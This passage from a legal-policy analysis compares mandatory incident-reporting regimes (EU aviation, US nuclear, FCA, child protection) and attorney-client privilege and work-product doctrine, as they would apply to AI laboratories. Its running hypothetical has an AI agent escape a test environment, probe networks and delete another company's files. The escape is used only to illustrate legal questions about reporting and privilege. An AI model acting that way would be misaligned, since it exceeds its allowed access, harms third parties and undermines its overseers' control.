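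A separate list of reportable events greatly reduces how much staff must judge risk themselves. Some entries, such as a collision, are plain facts, but others require the reporter to decide whether a fault could have endangered someone. A reporter who decides that it could not, and does not report it, does not break the rule, but one who suspects that an event is reportable should report it. In July 2026 the EU added drone incidents to the list, including loss of control and misreading of a drone's automation mode, according to Unmanned Airspace's *European Union updates incident mandatory reporting mechanism, extending drones and U-space coverage* (2026). The list now also covers abnormal system behavior caused by an information security incident.

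### What reporters get in return

The worker with the wrong loadsheet has reported himself. The regulation's preamble acknowledges that fear of self-incrimination can keep people quiet, and Article 16 offers three protections in response:

- The state must not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach of the law that it learned about only from a report.
- If disciplinary or administrative proceedings go ahead anyway, nobody may use the report against the reporter or anyone it mentions.
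- An employer may not penalize employees or contractors because of what a reporter disclosed.

All three protections are lost in cases of willful misconduct. They are also lost when someone shows "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility, and thereby causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The regulation elsewhere calls this gross negligence. A mechanic who forgets to refit a panel and reports it should keep his job, but one who signs for an inspection he never carried out has no protection.

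Workers also take a risk by not reporting. A worker mentioned in a colleague's report shares its protection, but the European Union states in the preamble that anyone who intentionally fails to make a report they had a duty to make should lose that protection and face penalties.

Article 16 gives much less protection than the use immunity that American courts require for compelled testimony. It leaves civil lawsuits to national law, and national criminal law overrides its ban on proceedings. EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* explains that a criminal case may therefore go ahead, but that aviation authorities are still barred from giving the report to judicial authorities. During a formal accident investigation, however, the competent national authority can release reports if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. Regulators can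 also suspend the worker's license or order retraining if safety requires it.

Unions accepted the broad reporting duty on these terms. In *ETF welcomes the new non-punitive occurrence reporting system* (2014), the European Transport Workers' Federation, which represents pilots and air traffic controllers, called the regulation a positive step toward a "just culture". In aviation, the phrase means that an organization tolerates honest mistakes but not recklessness.

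It was easier to impose the duty to report than to keep the promises made to staff. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that yearly reports in the central database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, more than air traffic growth alone would explain. Every country had to appoint a body to which staff could complain of unfair treatment, but only a few had done so, and 4 of 31 participants in an industry workshop knew whether their country had one. Only seven countries had any arrangement with their judicial authorities over the use of reports.

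It is also unclear how much the reports improved flight safety. Accidents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, but the Commission drew no firm conclusion about the cause. Reporting added to everyone's workload, and 23 of 25 industry representatives did not clearly understand what authorities did with reports. The Commission thought the lack of feedback discouraged people from reporting.

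### Nuclear plants and financial firms

American nuclear plants collect reports even more widely, but they act on most of them without involving the regulator. Federal quality rules (Criterion XVI of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50) require the plant's operator to identify and correct conditions that could harm quality. For significant problems, the operator must also find the cause and prevent a recurrence. Operators meet this duty through corrective action programs. Under the programs' procedures, staff and contractors are to write a "condition report" about anything wrong, from a leaking valve to a missing label. A screening team then grades each report, and a large plant may handle thousands a year.

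The federal duty falls on the operator, so a worker who ignores the procedure normally breaks a company rule, not the law. Only the most serious problems lead to a formal notification, such as the one Part 21 requires. But inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission review the programs and can read the underlying reports, including those the plant chose not to escalate.

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, staff reported a serious problem, but the people who screened their reports did not treat it as urgent. During a shutdown in 2000, staff photographed rust-colored deposits of boric acid on the lid of the reactor vessel and recorded them in the corrective action program. Managers let the reactor restart before anyone had fully cleaned and inspected the lid. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back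 the reactor's high-pressure water.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers an even larger share of the workforce but asks much less of most people. Its Individual Conduct Rule 3 requires staff to be "open and cooperative" with the FCA and other regulators. The rule applies to almost everyone at FCA-regulated firms except support staff such as receptionists, cleaners and security guards, and the FCA can fine individuals who break it.

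Rule 3 mainly requires employees to answer the regulator's questions. The FCA's guidance says that they need not report directly to the regulator unless reporting is part of their responsibilities, although anyone who obstructs a report takes on that responsibility. Senior managers have a separate duty to disclose what the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. A similar rule for AI laboratories would require an engineer to answer a regulator's questions about an escaped model honestly, but not to report the escape unprompted.

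### Does a wider duty find more problems?

The best evidence on the effects of requiring everyone to report comes from child protection. Most American states require only certain professionals to report suspected abuse, but about 18 require every adult to do so. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared the two groups of states using national data on 204,414 children reported as victims of physical abuse in 2013. It examined how many reports each group received, how many of those reports officials confirmed, and whether professionals' reports were more likely to be confirmed than the public's.

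Universal reporting duties were not associated with finding more children at risk, according to a summary of the study in Penn LDI's *Preventing Child Abuse*. Ho and colleagues concluded that such duties may not be the way to strengthen child protection. Child Trends, a research organization, later examined 2019 neglect reports and found that mandated reporting policies did not, overall, make reports more accurate.

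Neither study settles the question for workplaces. Both compared states that differ in many other ways, and both judged whether a report was true by whether officials confirmed it, although some real abuse is impossible to prove. Many members of the public may not know that the law requires them to report, whereas an employer can train all its staff. A universal duty at work would therefore probably change behavior more than a little-known state law.

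Kathryn Holland, Lilia Cortina and Jennifer Freyd analyzed the policies of 150 American universities in *Compelled Disclosure of College Sexual Assault* (2018). About 69% required all employees to report sexual assaults that students told them about, whether or not the student agreed, and another 19% required most employees to do the same. Reviewing existing research, they found little evidence for the supposed benefits of these policies and some signs of harm to survivors, who might stop confiding in staff. *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, a study of adolescents who had survived sexual assault, also described mandatory reporting as incompatible with their needs.

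In a laboratory, requiring every employee to report could discourage open discussion rather than betray a victim's confidence. An engineer unsure whether a model's odd behavior mattered might hesitate to ask colleagues who would have to report it. Aviation reduces this problem by limiting the duty to people directly involved, so a colleague who only hears about an incident need not report it.

The case for broad duties is stronger than these studies suggest. In 2009 Western Australia began to require police, teachers, doctors, nurses and midwives to report child sexual abuse. Ben Mathews and colleagues (2016) found that the average number of reports a year from these groups rose from 662 to 2,448, and that confirmed cases rose from 160 to 327. The share of reports that officials confirmed fell from about 24% to 13%, so investigators had to check many more reports to find twice as many abused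 children. The extra work may be worthwhile when each missed case is grave. But the new reporters were trained professionals, which supports extending the duty to people with relevant expertise rather than to every employee.

A duty to report also helps people who would otherwise have to defy a manager. In 2001 a graduate assistant at Penn State saw Jerry Sandusky, a former football coach, with a boy in the university's showers. He told the head coach, who told his superiors, but the university did not alert child welfare authorities. The Center for Health Journalism's *As states embrace mandatory reporting to curb child abuse, dissenters voice doubts* (2017) explains that Pennsylvania at the time required staff to report suspected abuse only to a supervisor. The state later made most people who work with children report to its hotline directly. The hotline could not keep up, and Pennsylvania's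 auditor general found that about 42,000 calls, more than a fifth of the total, went unanswered in 2015.

### An AI laboratory where everyone reports

A laboratory could already require every employee to report as a matter of company policy, and the system might work as it does in the nuclear industry. Staff would report anything odd, specialists would sort the reports, and the company would notify the government of the few that met a legal definition. A statute could go further and place a legal duty to report on the staff themselves.

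SB 53's definition of a "covered employee" leaves out contractors, so a company that required them to report would get their information without owing them the act's protection. Contractors include some of the people most likely to notice trouble, such as outside testers hired to make a model misbehave. European aviation rules give anyone in a listed job both a duty to report and protection for reporting, whoever employs them. Governor Newsom's November recommendations would extend SB 53's whistleblower protection to contractors but would not require them to report. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, recommends also protecting outside evaluators and their employees.

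Duplicate reports can add information. Under the aviation guidance, two ground handlers from the same company who find debris together need to file only one report, but staff of different organizations must each report the same event. Incidents involving AI agents justify more overlap. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an incident unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, and that people may end up with different "realities" of what happened. The engineer who received an alert, the evaluator who read the agent's transcript and the security analyst who saw the network traffic may each know a different part of the incident, in which case one report could not replace all three.

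A laboratory would also have to say what does not count as a report. Its monitoring software may raise many alerts a day, and requiring staff to pass on each one would make the important reports hard to find. It could follow aviation, where the duty does not cover automatic data until a person recognizes a problem.

The most important choice is who decides which reports go no further. Aviation companies must forward every report of a listed event, and EASA's guidance lets the regulator close minor ones on receipt. Nuclear operators decide for themselves which reports to forward, but inspectors can examine the rest. SB 53 gives AI developers much the same freedom, but gives Cal OES no power to examine the reports they keep to themselves. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES. A laboratory that chose to require reports from all its staff would learn more about its models,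 but the state might not receive any more information.

Ganz and Koch propose an anonymous internal channel, preferably overseen by the board and independent of executives and the legal team. The person who raised a concern would get monthly updates, and directors would see reports and responses every quarter. This would make it harder for one manager to bury a warning, though it would not help if the whole company preferred silence. Giving the regulator a right to inspect the internal log would address that without sending Cal OES thousands of trivial reports like those that overwhelmed Pennsylvania's hotline.

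A broad internal duty to report would also affect SB 53's 15-day deadline, which runs from the discovery of an incident but does not define discovery. If an engineer is required to report an incident and does so on Monday, the company would find it hard to argue that it discovered the incident only when a lawyer classified it two weeks later.

Under the reasoning in *Stevenson* and *Clark*, a statute requiring every engineer to report would not make engineers state agents merely because they reported what they already knew. The aviation definition of "aware" would help here, since it does not require anyone to search. Self-incrimination would be harder to avoid, because *Byers* offers little support for compelling people to explain their own mistakes. An American version would therefore be safer if it gave immunity in criminal cases, which Article 16 does not.

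### When reporting is part of the job

Many laboratory employees already report problems as part of their jobs. If a company dismisses a safety evaluator after she writes a damning report, it may argue that she was only doing her job, not blowing the whistle. Lawyers call such reports "duty speech", and if every employee had a duty to report, almost every warning would fall into that category.

The argument once succeeded in part in the nuclear industry. In 1984 two appeals courts considered the cases of quality control inspectors who said contractors had fired them for raising safety concerns at work. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems*, the Ninth Circuit held that federal law protected an inspector who took his concerns to his employer, because inspectors carry out part of the government's safety scheme. In *Brown & Root v. Donovan*, the Fifth Circuit held that the same law did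 not protect an inspector who had filed only internal reports. Congress sided with the inspectors in 1992 by expressly protecting employees who notify their employer.

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects disclosures to a manager or a government agency, "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that the section also protects someone who reports a violation the employer already knows about. The second engineer to report an incident therefore has as much protection as the first.

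Section 1102.5 protects a disclosure only if the employee reasonably believes that the information reveals a breach of the law, and a frightening test result at an AI laboratory may not reveal one. The section does not cover genuine independent contractors, but California's strict test treats some people whom companies call contractors as employees.

SB 53 fills the first gap, because it also protects warnings about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It does not repeat section 1102.5's words about job duties, so an employer might argue that it excludes warnings employees make in the course of their work. That argument should fail, because the act protects only people whose job involves dealing with these risks, and the exclusion would leave them with almost no protection.

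New York's general whistleblower law likewise protects disclosures "whether or not within the scope" of the employee's duties. Since 2022 it has also covered former employees and many independent contractors. Ganz and Koch note that states do not consistently protect duty speech, and they recommend that any AI whistleblower law protect it expressly and without a higher standard of proof.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law involving AI, or failures to respond to serious dangers that AI poses to the public. Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill uses much the same language as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud. In *Robinson v. Morgan Stanley*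 (2010), the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board held that Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports made as part of the job, so the bill would probably cover such reports too.

Even the strongest of these American laws protects an engineer less than Article 16 protects the ground worker with the wrong loadsheet. These laws protect the act of reporting but do not excuse the mistake reported. In California, an engineer who reports that she left a test environment connected to the internet can sue if the company dismisses her for reporting it. The company can defend itself with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed anyone who made that mistake, however it found out. A European airline that learned of the ground worker's mistake from his report could not dismiss him for it unless he had acted willfully or with gross negligence.

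## Lawyers' investigations and the primary-purpose test

After a serious incident, a laboratory usually asks its lawyers to find out what happened. Engineers tell the lawyers what they saw and sometimes what they got wrong. A regulator, a prosecutor or an injured outsider may later seek those answers, but attorney-client privilege often lets the laboratory withhold them. Privilege is harder to determine when the laboratory wanted a document partly for legal advice and partly for another reason, such as fixing a model or preparing a legally required report.

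### What *Upjohn* protects

In January 1976 auditors discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, an American drug company, had paid foreign government officials. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, sent a confidential questionnaire to its foreign managers. He and outside lawyers interviewed them and some 33 other officers and employees. Upjohn voluntarily sent the SEC a report disclosing some of the payments and gave a copy to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes. An official who read an AI laboratory's incident report could likewise ask for records of the interviews behind it.

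In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a federal appeals court's holding that privilege covered only the "control group", the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. Junior and middle-ranking employees can get a company into serious legal trouble, and they often have the information its lawyers need. Under the control group test, lawyers had to choose between interviewing these employees, which would create evidence for the other side, and accepting that they might never learn what had happened.

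The Court declined to write a general rule and relied on the facts of the case. Upjohn's managers had told employees to answer so that the company could get legal advice. The questions concerned the employees' own work, the employees knew why the lawyers were asking, and the company kept the answers confidential.

The IRS could still question the employees. Upjohn had given it a list of their names, and it had already interviewed about 25 of them. Reading the lawyers' notes would have been easier, but the Court did not consider convenience enough to override the privilege. Likewise, an engineer at an AI laboratory could not refuse to testify about when an agent escaped just because they had already told the company's lawyer.

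The privilege belongs to the company, so its lawyers usually begin an interview with an "Upjohn warning", telling the employee that they represent the company and that the company alone can decide whether to reveal what the employee says. A company that wants credit for cooperating can give an engineer's confession to prosecutors, and the engineer cannot use the company's privilege to stop it.

Upjohn's lawyers interviewed 86 people, seven of whom had already left the company, and the Court did not decide whether privilege covered those seven. Federal courts have generally extended it to former employees who talk about their old jobs, but Washington State's Supreme Court refused to do so in *Newman v. Highland School District* (2016). Staff often move between AI laboratories, so a company may have to interview people who now work for a competitor.

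Regulators must normally respect attorney-client privilege. The U.S. Supreme Court has noted that even a tax summons is subject to the traditional privileges, and in 1990 the California Supreme Court held that the state's Public Utilities Commission could not override attorney-client privilege. If California adopted LawAI's proposal to let Cal OES compel records, the office could probably obtain a laboratory's logs but not its lawyers' interviews, unless the legislature clearly provided otherwise.

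### A memo with two purposes

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment at a California laboratory and deletes files on another company's servers. The general counsel must decide whether SB 53 requires a report, and the other company may sue, so she asks the engineer who ran the test for a memo. The laboratory's safety policy also requires a memo after every escape so that the safety team can fix the cause.

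The engineer sends a four-page memo to the general counsel and the head of safety. In it, the engineer gives a timeline, recommends new controls, and admits that the team twice saw the agent probing the network in March and did nothing. The engineer does not ask a legal question. The other company sues and demands the memo.

Most American courts decide such cases with the primary-purpose test, under which a communication is privileged if its primary purpose was to obtain or give legal advice. They disagree about how strong the legal purpose must be when a communication also has other purposes.

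### The D.C. Circuit's broad version

The most generous version of the primary-purpose test comes from *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014). Harry Barko, a former employee of the defense contractor KBR, accused it of inflating costs and accepting kickbacks on military contracts in Iraq, and asked for the files of its internal investigation into the alleged fraud. Defense Department regulations required contractors to maintain compliance programs and investigate possible wrongdoing.

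The trial judge ordered KBR to hand over the files. He considered a communication privileged only if the company would not have made it "but for" the need for legal advice, and he thought KBR had investigated because regulations and its own policy required it to.

The D.C. Circuit vacated the order. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the trial judge's test would remove the privilege from internal investigations at every business legally required to have a compliance program. He also thought that courts often cannot identify a single main purpose when a communication has two overlapping ones. Courts should instead ask whether legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the communication. If it was, the privilege applies even when a regulation required the investigation.

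The trial judge had also relied on three differences from *Upjohn*: KBR had not consulted outside lawyers, non-lawyers had conducted many of the interviews, and nobody had told employees that the purpose was to obtain legal advice. The appeals court found that none of these mattered. KBR's legal department directed the work, and the employees knew the department was conducting a sensitive investigation.

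The precedent is very favorable to AI developers, because reporting laws will often be one of their reasons for investigating. In the D.C. Circuit, the engineer's memo is probably privileged because the general counsel needed it to advise on the report and the likely lawsuit, even though the engineer would have written one anyway under company policy.

Even under this ruling, the company would struggle to show that legal advice was a significant purpose if the safety team had investigated on its own and only sent the lawyers a copy of its findings. Privilege also would not cover the final incident report, because the company writes it to send to the government.

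### Courts that look for the main purpose

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, considered the question in *In re Grand Jury* (2021). A company and a law firm had refused to give a grand jury documents that mixed legal advice with tax work. They asked the court to apply the "because of" test that courts use for work-product protection, which depends on whether someone created the document because of the prospect of litigation. The court declined, and Judge Kenneth Lee warned that a broader test would encourage companies to involve lawyers in every business decision to hide it from later scrutiny.

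The court adopted the primary-purpose test but left open whether legal advice had to be "the" primary purpose or only "a" primary purpose, which is enough in the D.C. Circuit. Lee saw merit in Kavanaugh's reasoning but thought the choice would matter only in "truly close cases", such as when the legal and non-legal purposes were equally important. He also noted that Kavanaugh was writing about corporate investigations, where the reasoning fits better than it does in tax work.

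The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and then dismissed it on January 23, 2023. The law firm Troutman describes the dismissal as a one-line order stating that the Court should not have taken the case. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the justices had seemed worried at oral argument that the significant-purpose test could be abused. The question was still unsettled in January 2026 (Stanfel and Yu, *Navigating Privilege Law Patchwork In Dual-Purpose Comms*).

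The engineer's memo is one of Lee's close cases and comes from a corporate investigation, so in the Ninth Circuit the company could reasonably ask the court to adopt the D.C. Circuit's version of the test. Otherwise, the judge would have to decide whether the general counsel's questions or the safety policy mattered more as a reason for the memo, and the company would probably lose if they mattered equally.

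The judge could also protect only part of the document. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) notes that the trial judge in *In re Grand Jury* told the law firm to redact the legal advice from documents that were otherwise about preparing tax returns. But the engineer's memo contains no obvious legal section to redact.

The Fifth Circuit requires the company to prove that the primary purpose of a communication was to secure a legal opinion, legal services or help in a legal proceeding. Presnell on Privileges' *Court Rejects Privilege for Employee Review Group Despite In-House Lawyer's Presence* (2026) describes a case in which the chemical company Dow tried to withhold an employee's slide deck, arguing that the employee had made it so that Dow's lawyers could advise on a personnel matter. The court examined why the employee had created the deck and rejected the claim of privilege.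 The laboratory could face similar difficulty, because its own safety policy suggests a reason for the memo unrelated to legal advice.

### OpenAI's Slack messages

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, decides whether a communication is privileged by its "predominant purpose." In its leading case, *In re County of Erie* (2007), people who had been strip-searched at a county jail sought emails in which a county lawyer had assessed the search policy. The court held that the emails were privileged because their predominant purpose was legal advice, which it defined as applying legal principles to past or future conduct.

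A judge has applied this rule strictly to OpenAI. Authors and news publishers suing the company in New York for copyright infringement asked for internal messages that it had withheld. On October 1, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's claim of confidentiality for most of the documents at issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

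One set of messages concerned the deletion of Library Genesis, a collection of pirated books. *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), a post on the AI copyright litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes Wang's finding that the lawyers in the conversation never weighed in. A lawyer's only contribution was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear".

OpenAI had also set up a Slack channel, at its general counsel's direction, for seeking and giving legal advice. Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* explains that Wang refused to treat everything in it as privileged and examined each message separately. Some messages about model safety and training showed employees considering whether to ignore legal advice, but they were not privileged because they did not reveal what the advice was. Other passages stayed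 secret because they recorded what the lawyers had said about the legal risks of OpenAI's models.

Favro infers that technical problems with AI can be a proper subject of privileged advice. Even so, the engineer's memo looks more like the messages over which OpenAI lost its privilege claim. It describes a technical failure and recommends technical fixes, and a judge would find no legal question in it. The general counsel's request would be the company's best evidence for privilege, particularly if she had explained in writing what she needed to advise on. Some trial judges in New York have also found *County of Erie* compatible with the D.C. Circuit's approach, at least for internal investigations, including one in 2015 in litigation over faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars.

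A later ruling in the same litigation, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, illustrates the distinction between facts and advice. OpenAI's lawyers had written that the company deleted two sets of pirated books "due to their non-use". District Judge Sidney Stein (2026) held that this statement revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had not given up its privilege by making it. He also said OpenAI's lawyers had improperly told a witness not to answer a question about non-privileged facts behind the deletion.

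### When the company is already in legal trouble

The Sixth Circuit's *In re FirstEnergy Corp.* (2025) shows how much the circumstances of an investigation can help a company resist disclosure. In July 2020 federal prosecutors charged Larry Householder, then speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives, over an alleged scheme in which the power company FirstEnergy paid millions of dollars to get a $1.3 billion bailout. FirstEnergy's share price fell 45% in a day. The company and its board each hired a law firm to investigate, and shareholders suing the company asked for everything the two firms had produced.

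The trial judge ordered FirstEnergy to produce all the material from its investigations because he found that their predominant purpose was to make business decisions, according to LaVigne, in *Sixth Circuit Restores Privilege Protections in In re FirstEnergy Corp. Mandamus Decision*. The appeals court set the order aside because privilege depends on whether a company seeks legal advice, whatever it does with the advice afterwards. Almost any company facing such serious allegations would also have business reasons for consulting lawyers.

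The shareholders also argued that the law firms had only gathered facts. The court answered that lawyers cannot give legal advice without facts, and that these lawyers had assessed whether the company's conduct was lawful and what liability might follow.

The decision helps a laboratory that later uses its lawyers' findings to repair a test environment or discipline staff, but it might not protect the engineer's memo. FirstEnergy had received criminal subpoenas before it hired the lawyers, and it faced eight civil lawsuits within weeks. The laboratory faced only a possible lawsuit and a 15-day deadline, and its safety team had wanted the memo from the start. The laboratory's position would be much stronger if the incident had killed someone and the police were already investigating.

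### California's own rule

These federal tests do not govern every case in federal court, because Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies state privilege law to civil claims and defenses that rest on state law. If a case combines federal and state claims, federal courts usually apply federal privilege law to evidence relevant to both. The claims reported in California's suit against OpenAI arise under state law, so California privilege law should determine whether the Attorney General can read what OpenAI's engineers told its lawyers.

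California protects a lawyer's own advice very strongly. In the California Supreme Court case *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), Costco had asked an outside lawyer, Kelly Hensley, whether some of its warehouse managers were entitled to overtime pay. She interviewed two managers and wrote a 22-page letter. When employees later sued for unpaid overtime, the trial court had a referee read the letter, black out the legal advice and release the factual parts.

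The California Supreme Court held that the whole letter was privileged, including its account of the managers' duties. The plaintiffs could obtain the facts in other ways, such as by questioning the managers. The court also held that a judge may not order a company to disclose a communication it claims is privileged so that the judge can decide whether the privilege applies. Federal judges, by contrast, often read disputed documents in private, as the trial judge did in the KBR case.

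Under *Costco*, privilege depends on the dominant purpose of the relationship between lawyer and client. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Justice Ronald George warned in a separate opinion that this test might protect too much, and would have limited the privilege to communications made to seek or give legal advice. The difference matters for in-house lawyers, who also give business advice. In *City of Petaluma v. Superior Court* (2016), a California appeals court protected an investigation of a harassment complaint even though the outside lawyer had agreed only to find facts. The city had hired her for her legal skills, so that its own lawyer could advise it.

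None of this settles the status of the engineer's memo, because *Costco* did not decide whether the managers' statements to Hensley were privileged. That question falls under *D.I. Chadbourne, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1964), in which the California Supreme Court set out rules for employees' reports:

- An employee who merely witnessed an event is an independent witness, and the employee's statement is not privileged even if the employer required it for its lawyer.
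- If the employee's connection with the event comes from the job, so that reporting it is part of the company's ordinary business, the statement counts as the company's own.
- The employer's purpose in requiring the statement then decides whether it is privileged. If there is more than one purpose, the dominant one controls.

The engineer ran the test, so the memo is the company's statement. A colleague who noticed the alert while walking past a screen would be an independent witness, and the other company could probably obtain the colleague's statement however carefully the lawyers had requested it.

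The laboratory would then have to show that the general counsel's need for the memo was the dominant reason for requiring it. The standing safety policy makes that difficult, because it requires the same memo even when no lawyer wants it. Although the judge could not read the memo, the other company could show the court the policy and past memos that went only to the safety team. But if the general counsel described the memo in a letter of advice to the board, the whole letter would be privileged, including the passage about March.

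### England

English law has two main kinds of legal privilege. Legal advice privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers, including in-house lawyers, and their clients. Litigation privilege protects material created for the dominant purpose of adversarial proceedings that are under way or reasonably in contemplation.

English courts define the client narrowly for legal advice privilege. In *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), the Bank of England had appointed a small unit of officials to deal with its lawyers during an inquiry into its supervision of BCCI, a bank that had collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that only this unit was the client, so documents that other employees had prepared for the lawyers were not privileged. The result resembles the control group test that the U.S. Supreme Court had rejected in *Upjohn*.

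The Court of Appeal criticized this rule in *SFO v ENRC* (2018). ENRC, a mining company, had hired lawyers to investigate a whistleblower's allegations of corruption. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, later asked for the lawyers' notes of interviews with employees and others. The court suggested it would have abandoned the narrow definition if it could, but thought only the UK Supreme Court could do so.

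ENRC won most of its case through litigation privilege instead. The High Court had thought the company foresaw an investigation but not a prosecution. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that litigation privilege covers work done to avoid or settle a prosecution as well as to fight one.

In *R (Jet2.com) v Civil Aviation Authority* (2020), an airline challenging the regulator's criticism of it sought internal emails that the regulator's staff had sent to both lawyers and managers. The Court of Appeal held that legal advice privilege covers a communication only if its dominant purpose is to obtain or give legal advice. An email that mainly seeks managers' comments does not become privileged just because a lawyer also receives it.

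Legal advice privilege would not protect the engineer's memo, for two reasons. The engineer is probably not the client unless the laboratory has authorized them to deal with its lawyers on its behalf, and sending a copy to the head of safety suggests that legal advice was not the memo's dominant purpose. Litigation privilege would require the laboratory to show that it wrote the memo mainly to deal with the other company's expected lawsuit. A duty to inform a regulator would not be enough by itself, because reporting an incident is not adversarial litigation.

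### The European Union and the AI Office

The EU's Court of Justice recognized a privilege against the European Commission in *AM & S Europe v Commission* (1982), but only where the communication serves the client's rights of defense and the lawyer is independent and entitled to practice in a member state.

In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), Commission officials investigating a suspected cartel had searched offices in England and copied two emails between a manager and Akzo's in-house competition lawyer. The court refused to protect the emails, even though the lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar and owed the same professional duties as an outside lawyer. It reasoned that lawyers employed by a client are not fully independent, because they depend on it economically and are less able to resist its wishes.

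An earlier ruling in the same dispute is more relevant to the engineer's memo. The manager had compiled information from colleagues into a memo, which Akzo said he wrote to get advice from an outside lawyer. In 2007 the EU's General Court accepted that an internal document can be privileged even if nobody sends it to a lawyer, but only if its author wrote it exclusively to seek legal advice. Akzo had not proved that the manager's memo met this condition. No American test described above requires legal advice to be the only purpose, and the D.C. Circuit expressly rejected that requirement in KBR's case.

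These rulings concern competition law, and no court appears to have decided whether they apply to the AI Office. They probably do, because the AI Office is part of the Commission. The Court of Justice's doubts about in-house lawyers also apply outside cartel cases, since an AI company's general counsel depends on her employer as much as Akzo's lawyer did.

A laboratory could argue that the European Charter of Fundamental Rights requires broader protection outside competition cases. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for a Luxembourg law firm that had refused to give tax authorities its advice on a company's structure, and held that the Charter protects legal consultations in every area of law. But that case concerned independent lawyers, so it gives little support to a laboratory whose engineer wrote to an in-house lawyer.

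If *Akzo* applies, the AI Office could demand the engineer's memo even though an American court might protect it. Using an American outside law firm might not protect the memo from the AI Office, because *AM & S* requires a lawyer entitled to practice in Europe. A company that expects to report an incident to the AI Office therefore has reason to hire European lawyers before its engineers write anything to get legal advice. Waiver law determines whether handing the memo over in Brussels would end its protection in the United States.

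### Changing the memo

The table compares the memo with a second version. In that version, the other company has already threatened to sue, and the engineer writes the memo only for the laboratory's outside lawyers, who need it to advise on the claim.

| Court or legal system | Memo as the engineer wrote it | Memo written only for outside lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit | Probably privileged | Privileged |
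| Sixth Circuit | Uncertain | Privileged |
| Ninth Circuit | Uncertain, and depends on whether the court follows the D.C. Circuit | Privileged |
| Second Circuit | Probably not privileged | Privileged |
| Fifth Circuit | Probably not privileged | Privileged |
| California state law | Probably not privileged | Privileged, because the engineer was not a mere bystander |
| England | Not privileged | Litigation privilege, if the expected lawsuit was the dominant purpose |
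| EU, if *Akzo* applies to the AI Office | Not privileged | Privileged only if the lawyers are independent and can practice in Europe |

A careful general counsel would therefore ask for two documents. One would answer her questions and go only to the lawyers. The other would satisfy the safety policy, and the company would have to assume that an opponent could read it. Companies use a similar division when they hire outside technical firms.

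The division is harder to maintain in practice at an AI laboratory. The safety team cannot prevent another escape unless it knows that the agent probed the network in March and why nobody acted. If the second memo includes this, the other company can obtain the admission that the first was meant to protect. If the engineer leaves it out to preserve the privilege, the laboratory's safety records become less useful. The lawyers could show the first memo to the few people who need it to carry out the legal advice, but the more widely they circulate it for engineering reasons, the harder it becomes to call it confidential.

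## Technical incident reports and protection for litigation material

Work-product protection can keep a technical report secret even when attorney-client privilege does not. A report that an engineer or security firm writes in expectation of litigation can qualify even if it doesn't seek legal advice. But the protection usually fails if the company would have written much the same report anyway.

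The work-product doctrine comes from *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). A tugboat had sunk, killing five of its crew, and the owners' lawyer interviewed the survivors. The Supreme Court refused to let a victim's family have the lawyer's notes, partly because lawyers would stop writing things down if their opponents could read them. Under Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an opponent can still obtain factual material by showing that they substantially need it and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Opinions and legal theories about the case are much harder to obtain.

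### The "because of" test

Most federal appeals courts treat a document as prepared in anticipation of litigation if it was prepared because of the prospect of litigation. The leading explanation of this test is Judge Pierre Leval's opinion in *United States v. Adlman* (1998), a Second Circuit tax case. Sequa, an aerospace manufacturer, was considering a merger of two subsidiaries that would produce a huge tax loss. It expected the IRS to challenge the loss, and an accountant at Arthur Andersen wrote a 58-page memo analyzing the IRS's possible arguments and Sequa's chances of winning. Sequa went ahead with the merger and claimed a $35 million refund, and the IRS demanded the memo.

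The Fifth Circuit would have protected the memo only if its main purpose was to help with litigation, and Sequa had wanted it mainly to decide whether to merge the subsidiaries. Leval rejected that test because he thought a company should be able to get a candid assessment of a likely lawsuit before making a business decision, without having to give it to its opponent.

Under this test, a report gets no protection if the company would have created it "in essentially similar form irrespective of the litigation", even if it later proves useful in court. The Second Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Sequa would have had the memo written anyway.

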